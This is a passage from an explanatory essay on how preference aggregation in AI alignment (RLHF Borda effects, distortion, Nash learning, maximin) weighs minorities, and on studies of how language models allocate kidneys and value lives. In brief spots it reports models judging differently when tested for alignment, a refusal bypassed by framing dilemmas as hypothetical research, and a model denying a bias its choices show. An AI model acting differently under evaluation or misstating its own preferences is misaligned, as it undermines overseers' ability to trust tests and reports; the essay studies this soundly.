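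A Borda count differs from both a majority vote and a sum of utilities. Suppose users ask a chatbot for help with a project. It can reply with a detailed plan, a summary or a link, and every user always picks the reply they prefer.

| Answer | Utility for 60% of users | Utility for 40% of users | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 60% |
| Summary | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 70% |
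| Link | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 20% |

The plan has the highest average utility, and 60% of users prefer it to each of the other answers. But RLHF trains the chatbot to give the summary, because everyone prefers the summary to the link. If the company had left out the link, which is nobody's first choice, the plan would have won by 60% to 40% and the chatbot would have learned to give it instead.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that users can also gain by lying. If the 60% who want the plan pretended to prefer the link to the summary, the summary's Borda count would fall to 40% and the plan would win.

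### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

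To put numbers on this, suppose 80% of users gain 0.05 if the chatbot drops the information and 20% lose 0.9. Average utility changes by

$$0.8 \times 0.05 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = -0.14.$$

Adding up everyone's gains and losses with equal weights would favor keeping the information. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the answer without it wins 80% of the comparisons. With only two answers, the Borda count just counts how many people prefer each one, with no cut-off for small gains or losses, so a gain of 0.05 counts as much as a loss of 0.9.

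A better analysis of the same votes could not fix this. If the low-income students lost only 0.1 each, the votes would still split 80 to 20, but dropping the information would now raise average utility by 0.02. The company would see the same votes whether it should follow the majority or overrule it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the higher average utility, however many the company collects.

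They also warn that a system that gives full weight to intense preferences could cater to the most extreme people. A Borda count limits their influence.

The danger depends partly on what the company asks. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that annotators usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, not whether they would enjoy it. A rich annotator who follows such instructions might well rate the answer with the grant information higher. This is a fair defence of RLHF with well-instructed annotators, but not of training on users' own reactions.

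### When strength of feeling gets through

People don't always pick the answer they prefer, and their mistakes carry information. Someone who barely cares will often choose the other answer, while someone with a lot at stake rarely will. If each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, a person for whom answer $a$ is better than answer $b$ by $d$ units of utility chooses $a$ with probability $\sigma(\beta d)$. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. With the Pell Grant figures, the results are:

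| $\beta$ | High-income users who choose to drop the information | Low-income users who choose to drop it | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 29% | 47% |
| 5 | 56% | 1% | 45% |
| 10 | 62% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| 50 | 92% | 0% | 74% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 0% | 80% |

At $\beta = 5$, RLHF keeps the information, even though 80% of users would be slightly better off without it. RLHF starts to favor dropping it when $\beta$ is just above 10.

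When $\beta$ is small, the margin of victory is close to $\beta/2$ times the difference in average utility, so the vote works almost like adding up utilities. But at $\beta = 5$, low-income students already vote against dropping the information almost 100% of the time, so their opposition barely grows as $\beta$ rises further. Meanwhile, the high-income users' mild preference for dropping it keeps producing more votes, so more reliable choices lead to a worse decision here.

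A company could also learn how strongly people feel by asking the same person the same question many times. At $\beta = 5$, a high-income user would choose to drop the information in 56% of the repetitions and a low-income user in 1%, and the company could calculate the gain of 0.05 and the loss of 0.9 from those rates. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions this takes, and notes that a company may struggle to get even a few from the same user. People may also remember their earlier answer and repeat it. At $\beta = 50$, a low-income student would pick the wrong answer about three times in $10^{20}$ attempts, so no realistic number of repetitions would show how much the grant matters to them.

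*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes timing people's responses instead. Under its assumptions, choices and response times together identify the option with the highest average utility, given enough data. This would be much cheaper than repeating questions. But a quick response may only mean that the answers were short or the annotator was in a hurry, so a company would have to check whether speed reflects how much people care.

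### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method delivers}}.$$

Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the method has unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would be perfect.

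Suppose high-income users get a utility of 0.05 if the chatbot drops the grant information and 0 if it keeps it, while low-income users get 0 if it drops the information and 0.9 if it keeps it. Average utility is then 0.18 for keeping the information and 0.04 for dropping it. At $\beta = 50$, RLHF trains the chatbot to drop it, so the best choice has 4.5 times the average utility of the one RLHF produces. This ratio depends on where the utility scale starts. If everyone had 0.1 more whatever the chatbot did, the averages would be 0.28 and 0.14, and the ratio would be only 2. Distortion therefore needs a fixed zero point, while comparing plain sums of utility does not.

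Some loss is unavoidable. When each user makes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 1.08 at $\beta = 1$, 2.5 at $\beta = 5$ and 25 at $\beta = 50$. For large $\beta$ it is close to $\beta/2$.

The proof uses a population whose votes split evenly between any two answers. In an example with $\beta = 5$, one of many possible answers is special. About 20% of users get a utility of 1 from the special answer and 0 from any other. The remaining 80% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from any other. The minority nearly always votes for the special answer, while the majority votes against it only 62% of the time, so it wins half its comparisons. The other answers also tie with each other, so the votes don't reveal which answer is special, even though its average utility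 is 0.20 compared with 0.08 for the rest. With many answers, a method that has to guess will almost always pick one of the others, which lowers average utility by a factor of about 2.5.

The size of the loss depends on the shape of the curve $\sigma$. At $\beta = 5$, a very mild preference shifts a person's vote by 1.25 percentage points for each hundredth of a unit of utility at stake, while a preference worth a full unit shifts it by only about half a percentage point per hundredth. Mild preferences therefore get up to 2.5 times as much weight per unit of utility as the strongest ones, and up to 25 times as much at $\beta = 50$.

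### Nash learning and RLHF

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other mix the company allows, rather than giving each answer a single score. In the example of the plan, the summary and the link, it chooses the plan because a majority prefers it to each alternative.

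The proof that it achieves the bound takes only a few lines. Write $U_N$ for the average utility of the Nash mix and $U^*$ for that of the best allowed mix. The steepest slope of the curve and its average slope over a full unit of utility give

$$\text{win rate of the Nash mix against the best mix} - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\,(L\,U_N - \ell\,U^*),$$

where $L = 1/4$ and $\ell = (\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$. The Nash mix wins at least half the time, so the left side cannot be negative. It follows that $U^*/U_N$ is at most $L/\ell$, which equals the unavoidable factor.

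Gölz and colleagues obtained these results:

| Method | Distortion with no limit on how far the model can move | Distortion when it must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about $\beta/2$ | at least about $\beta/2$ |
| Nash learning | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF | at least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

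The exponential result sounds alarming, but it needs an odd situation. Take $\beta = 10$ and three answers, X, Y and Z:

| Answer | Utility for 9,998 users in 10,000 | Utility for the other 2 | Average utility | Wins per 10,000 comparisons with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 2.5 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | – |

X beats Y in 73% of direct comparisons, but Y does slightly better than X against Z. If the company compares each of them with Z more than about 21,000 times as often as it compares them with each other, the reward model ranks Y above X. Training then shifts the chatbot to Y, provided that the starting model almost never gives answer Z and the limit on how far training can move the model keeps Z rare. Users get about 1/500 of the utility that X would have given them.

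In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues revised the original study's conclusion about RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up that shares an author with that study. They traced the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model would give. When the two match and the company also caps extreme scores, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. A company can get close to this by collecting comparisons of answers that its own starting model wrote.

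*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually fail just because users differ. That holds for the extreme losses, but when people choose reliably, even the best possible method can lose most of the achievable utility. When there are only two answers, Nash learning follows the majority, so at $\beta = 50$ it would drop the Pell Grant information, as RLHF does.

The same mathematics applies to some public rankings of chatbots. Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between anonymous answers from two models, fits a single Bradley–Terry scale to everyone's votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top model may be far less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. The site also compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, which could distort the ranking further.

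### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot can give different people different answers, whereas a hospital can give a liver to only one patient. If the college chatbot had data on students' incomes, it could mention the grant only to those with low incomes. Average utility would then be 0.22, compared with 0.18 if it always mentioned the grant.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method for limiting distortion in overlapping groups all at once. Their program keeps a separate lottery over answers for each group, such as parents or people under a certain age. Someone who belongs to several groups gets an answer drawn from a weighted mix of those groups' lotteries. After each comparison, the program updates the lotteries and weights for all of that person's groups. With enough data, distortion in every group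 stays within the unavoidable factor. Distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favourite answer, provided the chatbot is allowed to move far enough from its starting point to give that answer.

They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison for each person used in training, learned from these, and then measured utility using the ratings of people they had set aside. A second test used ratings of six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, which a language model had produced while playing people of different ages and backgrounds. For each method, the researchers recorded the distortion of the worst-served group:

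| Method | Coffee ratings | Ratings by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, same lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Groupwise program with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal chance of every answer, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A figure of 1.28 means that the best single lottery for the worst-served group would have given its members 28% more utility than they got. On the coffee ratings, the untrained lottery beat both methods that learned one lottery for everybody. Those methods raised average utility but lowered it for several groups. Most of the groupwise method's advantage over Nash learning therefore comes from avoiding these losses, and its advantage over the untrained lottery is much smaller.

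The main tests also assumed that people always choose the answer they rated higher, except in ties. This assumption makes $\beta$ infinite, and the theory then guarantees nothing. At $\beta = 4$, where the theory applies, the result on the coffee ratings was similar, at 1.09 compared with 1.27 for Nash learning.

The method is also limited in practice because the company must name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, during and after training. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a sample of the data. A company might not think to define the group that needs protection, and a student might not want to tell a chatbot how much their parents earn.

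Each group's distortion compares what the group gets with what it would get under the best single lottery for that group, not with what other groups get. A group that does badly under every available answer can therefore have a distortion of 1, the best possible score. The method also gives no priority to people who are badly off, and it has no way to resolve cases where an answer that pleases one user harms someone else.

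### Maximin for groups of users

In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a way to protect minorities called MaxMin-RLHF. It fits a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and then applies maximin to the groups. The chatbot $\pi$ is the one that achieves

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_u(x,y)\bigr] - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Maximin can fail a small group it is meant to protect, because the group supplies few comparisons and its reward model may therefore be poor. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the original experiments, in which a model wrote film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The minority fared worse when it supplied fewer comparisons, and it needed to supply about 20% of the data to do roughly as well as the majority.

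Their remedy is to learn what all groups have in common from the full set of comparisons, and to use each group's own data only for the differences. In their experiments, this raised the win rate by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. The approach seems sensible, since people who disagree about length may still agree about grammar and accuracy. It will help less if the minority's needs have little in common with anyone else's.

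Maximin requires knowing which group is worse off, and more data would not reveal this, because comparisons show only the differences between a group's scores for different answers. Adding the same number to all of a group's scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged. In the Pell Grant example, suppose high-income users have a utility of 0.05 without the grant information and 0 with it, while low-income users have 0 and 0.9. High-income users' utility can never exceed 0.05, so they look like the neglected group. If the chatbot may choose at random, maximin drops the information 95% of the time, because that gives each group an average utility of about 0.047.

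If high-income users are much better off in general, with utilities of 0.95 and 0.9, they still gain 0.05 and make the same choices, but maximin now always keeps the information. The two situations produce identical data, so whoever builds the system needs outside knowledge about which students are badly off.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a less drastic way to protect individuals. A company can maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities while limiting how much any person or group may lose. Maximin is a special case of this method. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted total of the same list of features, so a model's effects can be written as one number per feature. Finding the best model is then a standard optimisation problem, to which a company can add the limit on losses.

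For example, suppose dropping the grant information gained each high-income user 0.3 instead of 0.05. The sum would then favour dropping it, by 0.24 to 0.18. If the company let no user lose more than 0.1 on average, compared with always keeping the information, the chatbot could drop it at most one time in nine. Somebody has to choose that limit, as with the cut-off in a headcount.

Siththaranjan and colleagues take a similarly cautious approach when nobody knows which groups exist. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer or judge it by different standards. The company can then rank answers by the low end of their ranges.

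They tried this on a dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the dangerous answer 25% of the time. The best version of the cautious method preferred it 13% of the time, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Caution makes sense for dangerous requests because one group of annotators was looking for harm. In the college example it could backfire, since an answer about grants that most users find useless might also have a wide range.

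### Choosing whom to ask

A company can also influence the result by deciding whose opinions to collect. Human annotators are expensive, so some companies pay them to label only part of the data and use a language model to predict what people would choose. The predictions may be accurate for some people and inaccurate for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed a method for spending a limited budget on the people whose preferences the data represent badly.

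For each person $i$ they define $U_i$, which equals 1 minus the average squared error in the labels that represent that person. They then choose which comparisons to send to humans so as to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho},$$

where $w_i$ is a weight for people who matter more to the application, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and a lower $\rho$ gives more priority to people with poor labels. In their main priority setting, with $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a small improvement counts more than four times as much for a person with $U_i = 0.6$ as for one with $U_i = 0.9$. Members of a chosen target group also count double.

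This rule is prioritarian in form, but it measures the accuracy of labels, not well-being. A rich user whose tastes the language model predicts badly gets priority over a poor user whose tastes it predicts well. Even accurate data about low-income students would not help them if the company then pooled everyone's votes into one score.

With these settings, human labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive quality between a chatbot trained only on predicted labels and one trained only on true labels. The method also did better than choosing the comparisons at random. But the people in these training experiments were synthetic characters, and their "human" labels came from an existing dataset. The target group was a random tenth of the characters, so the experiments do not show how well the method would serve a real disadvantaged group.

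Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people most exposed to a harm. If most annotators fail to notice a certain kind of racist or sexist language, a majority vote will train the chatbot to allow it. A company could instead choose annotators from the groups that such language targets, or follow whichever person objects most strongly. For questions about copying protected work, it could give the copyright holders a veto.

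There are two arguments for giving more weight to the answers of annotators who face a serious harm. One is that they have a stronger claim to protection. The other is that they often know more about the harm, so their answers are better evidence even for a company that only wants to maximise total welfare. The second argument is easier to accept because a company can test it, for instance by checking whether these annotators' judgments predict later complaints.

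In the version of the Pell Grant example without mistakes, each low-income student's vote would have to count more than four times as much as anyone else's to keep the information. A company that knows enough to set that weight already knows that the grant matters a great deal to these students and could tell the chatbot to mention it. The proposal is more useful where nobody at the company would recognise the harm without asking.

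### Pooling votes on moral questions

Researchers have also pooled choices to decide moral questions directly. The Moral Machine, a website that MIT researchers launched in 2016, asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare when it could not spare everyone. In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used the choices of 1.3 million visitors to build a system that could decide new cases. They fitted a formula to each visitor's choices, with weights for features of the people at risk, then averaged the weights across visitors.

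Averaging can produce a moral rule that no voter holds. Suppose 60% of voters care only about the number of lives saved and value each person at 1. The other 40% care only about the years people have left and value each decade at 0.25. Under the average rule, a person is worth 0.6 plus 0.1 for each decade left. Suppose a car can spare either two people with five years left each or one child with eighty years left. The pair scores 1.3 and the child 1.4, so the car spares the child, although 60% of voters would have spared the pair.

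The result also depends on the scale of the voters' weights, which has no ethical significance. If the voters who care about years had valued each decade at 0.1, they would still choose the child, but the average rule would give the pair 1.24 and the child 0.92, so the car would spare the pair. In a formula of this kind, larger weights usually mean that a person chooses more consistently. Averaging therefore gives the moral views of people who choose consistently more influence than those of people who find the question hard.

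Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton studied this kind of averaging in 2023 for a population with a majority and a minority. They found that even if everyone is honest, the minority wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and it wins fewer as the groups' views move further apart. If both sides exaggerate and the result stabilizes, the majority wins every dispute.

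Random dictatorship, a rule that picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, avoids that outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody can gain by lying under this rule, and that a single model can match its average effect on everyone's welfare. A 20% minority would get its way about 20% of the time. The method still doesn't account for how much is at stake, and in the Pell Grant example it would leave out the information in four conversations out of five.

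A deeper objection applies to every method of pooling moral opinions. If 60% of voters believe that a car should always save the larger group, that doesn't show that they are right. Taurek would not have accepted a poll as an answer to his argument, and Parfit did not use one in his reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly distinguish a procedure for reaching decisions from a standard for judging whether those decisions are right. They treat expressed preferences as information about what matters, which a designer still has to interpret.

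Harsanyi's theorem on adding up utilities, which alignment researchers often cite to justify pooling, concerns how good each outcome is for each person. A vote on whom a car should hit doesn't measure this, because a voter may choose to spare a child without expecting to gain anything from it.

Defenders of voting can reply that somebody has to program the car, and that a rule most people accept has a better claim to govern a public road than an engineer's private opinion. This is a good argument for consulting the public, and it holds even if the majority is wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want the people affected to have a say, but would prefer that they negotiate standards that can be justified to everyone instead of having their answers averaged. Negotiation at least lets people give reasons and change their minds.

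Any method a developer uses needs a rule for combining conflicting opinions. Counting every opinion equally ignores how strongly people hold their opinions and how much they stand to lose. Weighing opinions means deciding whose should count for more. Developers can't avoid choosing between counting and weighing by holding a vote, because they must make that choice before adding up the votes.

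## Language models asked who should be helped

Kidney exchanges and Britain's liver scheme follow rules that anyone can look up. There is no such rule for how a language model chooses whom to help, so researchers give it many choices and work out which rule fits its answers.

### Two patients and one kidney

Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (September 2026) reported that chatbots make less nuanced decisions than doctors about who gets a kidney, but it mistakenly described the human participants as doctors. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State University press release, describes them as research participants with no specified medical training.

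*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the news, compared nine models with people who had made the same choices in earlier experiments. The researchers first posted it in 2025 and presented it at a conference in June 2026. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and three versions of Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro). All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer models may answer differently.

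Every question involved one kidney and two patients who needed it, so the models could not choose by comparing how many patients each option would help. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, daily drinks before diagnosis or number of dependent children. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. Like most people, the models generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers.

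The models disagreed about children, the only feature that involved other people affected by the choice. GPT-4o always chose the patient with more children when the two were otherwise alike, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer in 65% to 92% of runs. But GPT-4o always chose a childless 18-year-old over a 32-year-old with two children, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the parent in 97% of runs.

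The second experiment used the eight patient profiles from Freedman and colleagues' survey of 289 people. All nine models agreed with people about the top two profiles and the bottom two. They differed over the four in the middle, as these shares of comparisons won show:

| Patient | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, five drinks a day, no cancer | 63% | 60% | 72% | 43% |
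| 70, one drink a month, no cancer | 56% | 58% | 47% | 68% |
| 30, five drinks a day, cancer in remission | 44% | 42% | 53% | 34% |
| 70, one drink a month, cancer in remission | 36% | 41% | 31% | 51% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the patients as people did. DeepSeek-R1 put age first and Llama 3.3 70B put drinking first, and each used the other features mainly to break ties. This is a weighted sum with one weight so large that the other features cannot offset it. People were more willing to trade one feature against another.

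In harder cases, on which 150 human respondents had disagreed, the models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to the hours a patient could work afterwards, and less to time spent waiting. The models were therefore closer to a rule that adds up benefits, though hours of work may benefit an employer more than the patient.

The models were also much more predictable than people. In the first experiment, 17.3% of people's answers gave the kidney to the patient the majority did not choose. The models went against their own usual choices less often, from 0.24% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

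One person asked the same question 60 times might be just as predictable as a model. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital relying on one model would query it repeatedly. That is a good reason to worry about patients whose profile always loses, but it doesn't show that a model is more certain than an individual person.

A version that also offered a coin flip provides better evidence on that point. People regularly chose the coin, but the models hardly ever did, even when the researchers reworded the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney". Taurek's critics reject a coin toss between groups of different sizes, but many of them would accept one between two people with equal claims.

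Further training helped only partly. After training on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, Qwen3 14B predicted 77% of those people's other choices, up from 58%, but a simple decision tree was just as accurate. The trained models also began to choose coin flips, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had made a firm choice.

Some of the rankings depended on how the researchers ran the conversation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they could see their earlier answers, but put age first when every question came in a fresh conversation.

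### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used forced choices to estimate how a model trades lives in one group against lives in another. Their method has four steps:

1. They show the model two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in two countries, and tell it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually ask ten times and present the outcomes in both orders.
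2. They give each outcome an average utility and a variance, and adjust these until the following formula fits the model's choices as well as possible:

$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi(d/s).$$

Here $d$ is the average utility of $x$ minus that of $y$, and $s$ is the square root of the sum of their variances. The function $\Phi$ uses the normal distribution to turn $d/s$ into a probability.

3. For each group, they fit a curve $U(N) = a\ln N + b$, where $N$ is the number of lives.
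4. They find the numbers at which two groups' curves give equal utility. If both curves have the same $a$, the exchange rate is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}.$$

GPT-4o weighted one Japanese life the same as about ten American lives, and one atheist life the same as about ten Christian lives. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States.

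Under the formula in step 4, a model that favours one nationality only slightly can still have an extreme exchange rate if $a$ is low, meaning that its choices respond weakly to the number of lives. If $b_2 - b_1$ is 1.15, for example, the exchange rate is about three to one when $a$ is 1 and about ten to one when $a$ is 0.5.

The main evidence that these utilities are more than noise is their consistency. The largest models had cyclic preferences (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions, added typos or relabelled the options.

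The order of the options sometimes mattered. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. In either order, it picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, so Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it. They average the answers from the two orders, which turns such cases into a tie.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the middle option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

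This is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-4o will volunteer a preference between nationalities. It is weaker evidence against the ten-to-one rate, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings for each country and did not calculate exchange rates. If nationality only broke ties, GPT-4o should still save ten Americans over one Japanese person. A better test would offer that choice with a neutral option and see whether GPT-4o stops choosing "No preference" as the gap between the numbers grows.

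Neutral answers are common in other models too. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences in general terms and included "equal" and "depends" as options, those two options made up between 48.2% and 100% of answers, depending on the model. Forced-choice questions hide this neutrality, but a neutral answer doesn't settle a choice that has to be made, such as which patient should get a hospital's only available kidney.

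### Moral Machine dilemmas

Researchers have also given language models the driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine website. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. These tests measure how much each feature of the people at risk affects their chance of being spared when everything else stays the same.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) found that many models had an effect above 0.5 for the number of people. If a car must spare exactly one of two groups, an effect of 0.5 means sparing the larger group 75% of the time. Human respondents also favour larger groups. Some models showed the same preference as humans but more strongly, with an effect larger by about 0.3 or more. A gap of that size could raise the rate from 75% to 90%.

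Summary scores can obscure such differences. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) combines nine effects into a single measure of distance from human answers. If two models match on everything else, one whose effect for numbers is 0.3 above the human value gets the same score as one whose effect is 0.3 below it. The first model decides by something close to a headcount, while the second may often save the smaller group.

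Everyone in a Moral Machine dilemma faces death, so a model that always saves the larger group could be either counting people or weighing their losses. Age is a partial exception, because a child who dies usually loses more years of life than an old person.

Models also stop favouring the larger number when saving it means killing someone more directly. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of eight models would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Gemini would also push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, but the models generally treated pushing as worse than pulling the lever, as people do.

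*CORDA* (2026) reports the same pattern in ten models. All of them pulled the lever in the trolley problem in more than 90% of runs, but models let five patients die rather than kill a healthy person, often even when told to minimise total harm. The study attributes this to safety training, which may have taught models to avoid certain answers whatever rule they are given.

That explanation is plausible, but the instruction was also ambiguous. If harm means making someone worse off than they are now, as in one version of Beckers and colleagues' definition, killing the healthy patient does harm and leaving the five alone does not. A model could then refuse to kill and still minimise harm.

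### Numbers against severity

To tell counting from weighing, a test has to vary both how many people are harmed and how badly. Two series of questions would be enough to separate the main rules, one on how many broken fingers outweigh a lost leg and the other on how many lost legs outweigh a death. Suppose everyone starts equally well off, and a broken finger counts as 1 unit of harm, a lost leg as 100 and a death as 1,000.

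| Rule | Fingers needed to outweigh a leg | Legs needed to outweigh a death |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount without a cut-off | 2 | 2 |
| Headcount with a cut-off between a finger and a leg | no number is enough | 2 |
| Unweighted sum | 101 | 11 |
| Limited aggregation, if legs are relevant to death but fingers are not relevant to legs | no number is enough | 11 |
| Maximin | no number is enough | no number is enough |

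The kidney study varied the benefit to each patient but always compared one patient with another. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) comes closer. It asked 20 models to act as a country's leader and decide whether to start a war, and varied five forecasts, including civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each forecast was either low or high, which gave 32 combinations. Each model judged every combination ten times in each of two conditions, giving 12,800 answers.

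This design can show whether more civilian victims affect a model's judgement more than a higher economic cost does. But it uses "low" and "high" rather than numbers, so it can't show how many people's small financial losses would outweigh a death. The study's other finding, stated in its title, is a reason for caution about all tests of this kind, because a model that judges differently when tested for alignment may also judge differently at work.

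Severity also matters for whether a model has a stable rule. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked five models to choose between moral violations at different levels of severity. Four of the five looked consistent when the researchers pooled answers across severity levels and presentation orders, but Gemini's apparent consistency disappeared when they examined each set of cases separately. Pooled totals can still look orderly when a model ranks three wrongs in the same order in two sets but makes circular choices in a third.

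*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) instead tests how models share out a resource among many people. A model assigns jobs over many rounds, and the benchmark scores both the efficiency of the result and how equally the work is spread. Limiting the length of the model's answers pushed it further towards efficiency, while threats or temptations in the prompt could push it towards equality. A company that shortened answers to save money might unintentionally change who gets work.

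### Whether models follow the rules they state

According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly, even though its forced choices imply otherwise. Both the choices and the denial are answers to prompts, not decisions about actual people, so the choices don't necessarily show real values that the denial conceals. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a helpful approach to a related problem. Some of its prompts tell a model to find the allocation that is best for the worst-off person or has the largest total, while others ask which allocation the model considers fairest. Comparing the answers can help show whether a model rejects a rule or can't work out what the rule requires.

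Some evidence suggests that fitted utilities predict answers to less artificial questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for effects of a model's preferences on its work. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Most of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved among different nationalities, religions or animal species, and the rest were policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices they had set aside, so these newer models also had consistent rankings.

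The researchers then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see the outcome preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. Models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so the outcomes in the prompt could affect quality.

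Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence of goals that guide a model's other behaviour. Their result is reassuring about a model that translates documents, but much less so about one that an agency uses to rank applicants for aid, because that model's job is to make forced choices. Even a preference that only breaks ties could decide who gets help in thousands of cases.

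The agency would also need to test the whole system it plans to use. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models were more willing to harm one person directly for the sake of others when they discussed a dilemma in groups of three than when they answered alone. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models frequently refused Moral Machine dilemmas at first, and the researchers got answers by presenting the dilemmas as hypothetical research. An agency can't infer from those answers what the same model would do with a real list of applicants. It might refuse, choose differently or rank everyone without comment.

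## What the public accepts

Public agencies need people to accept their rules, especially rules for allocating donated organs. Researchers have used surveys and games played for real money to study what people accept. The experiment closest to the problem of small harms spread over many people is a game in which one player can help another at a group's expense.

### One payer or forty

In *One, Two, Many* (2017), Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues had a "decider" choose how many units of a good to provide. Each unit could benefit the decider, a poorer "receiver" or both. It also took the same fixed amount from every "payer", whether there were 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of them, so the total cost per unit grew with the number of payers.

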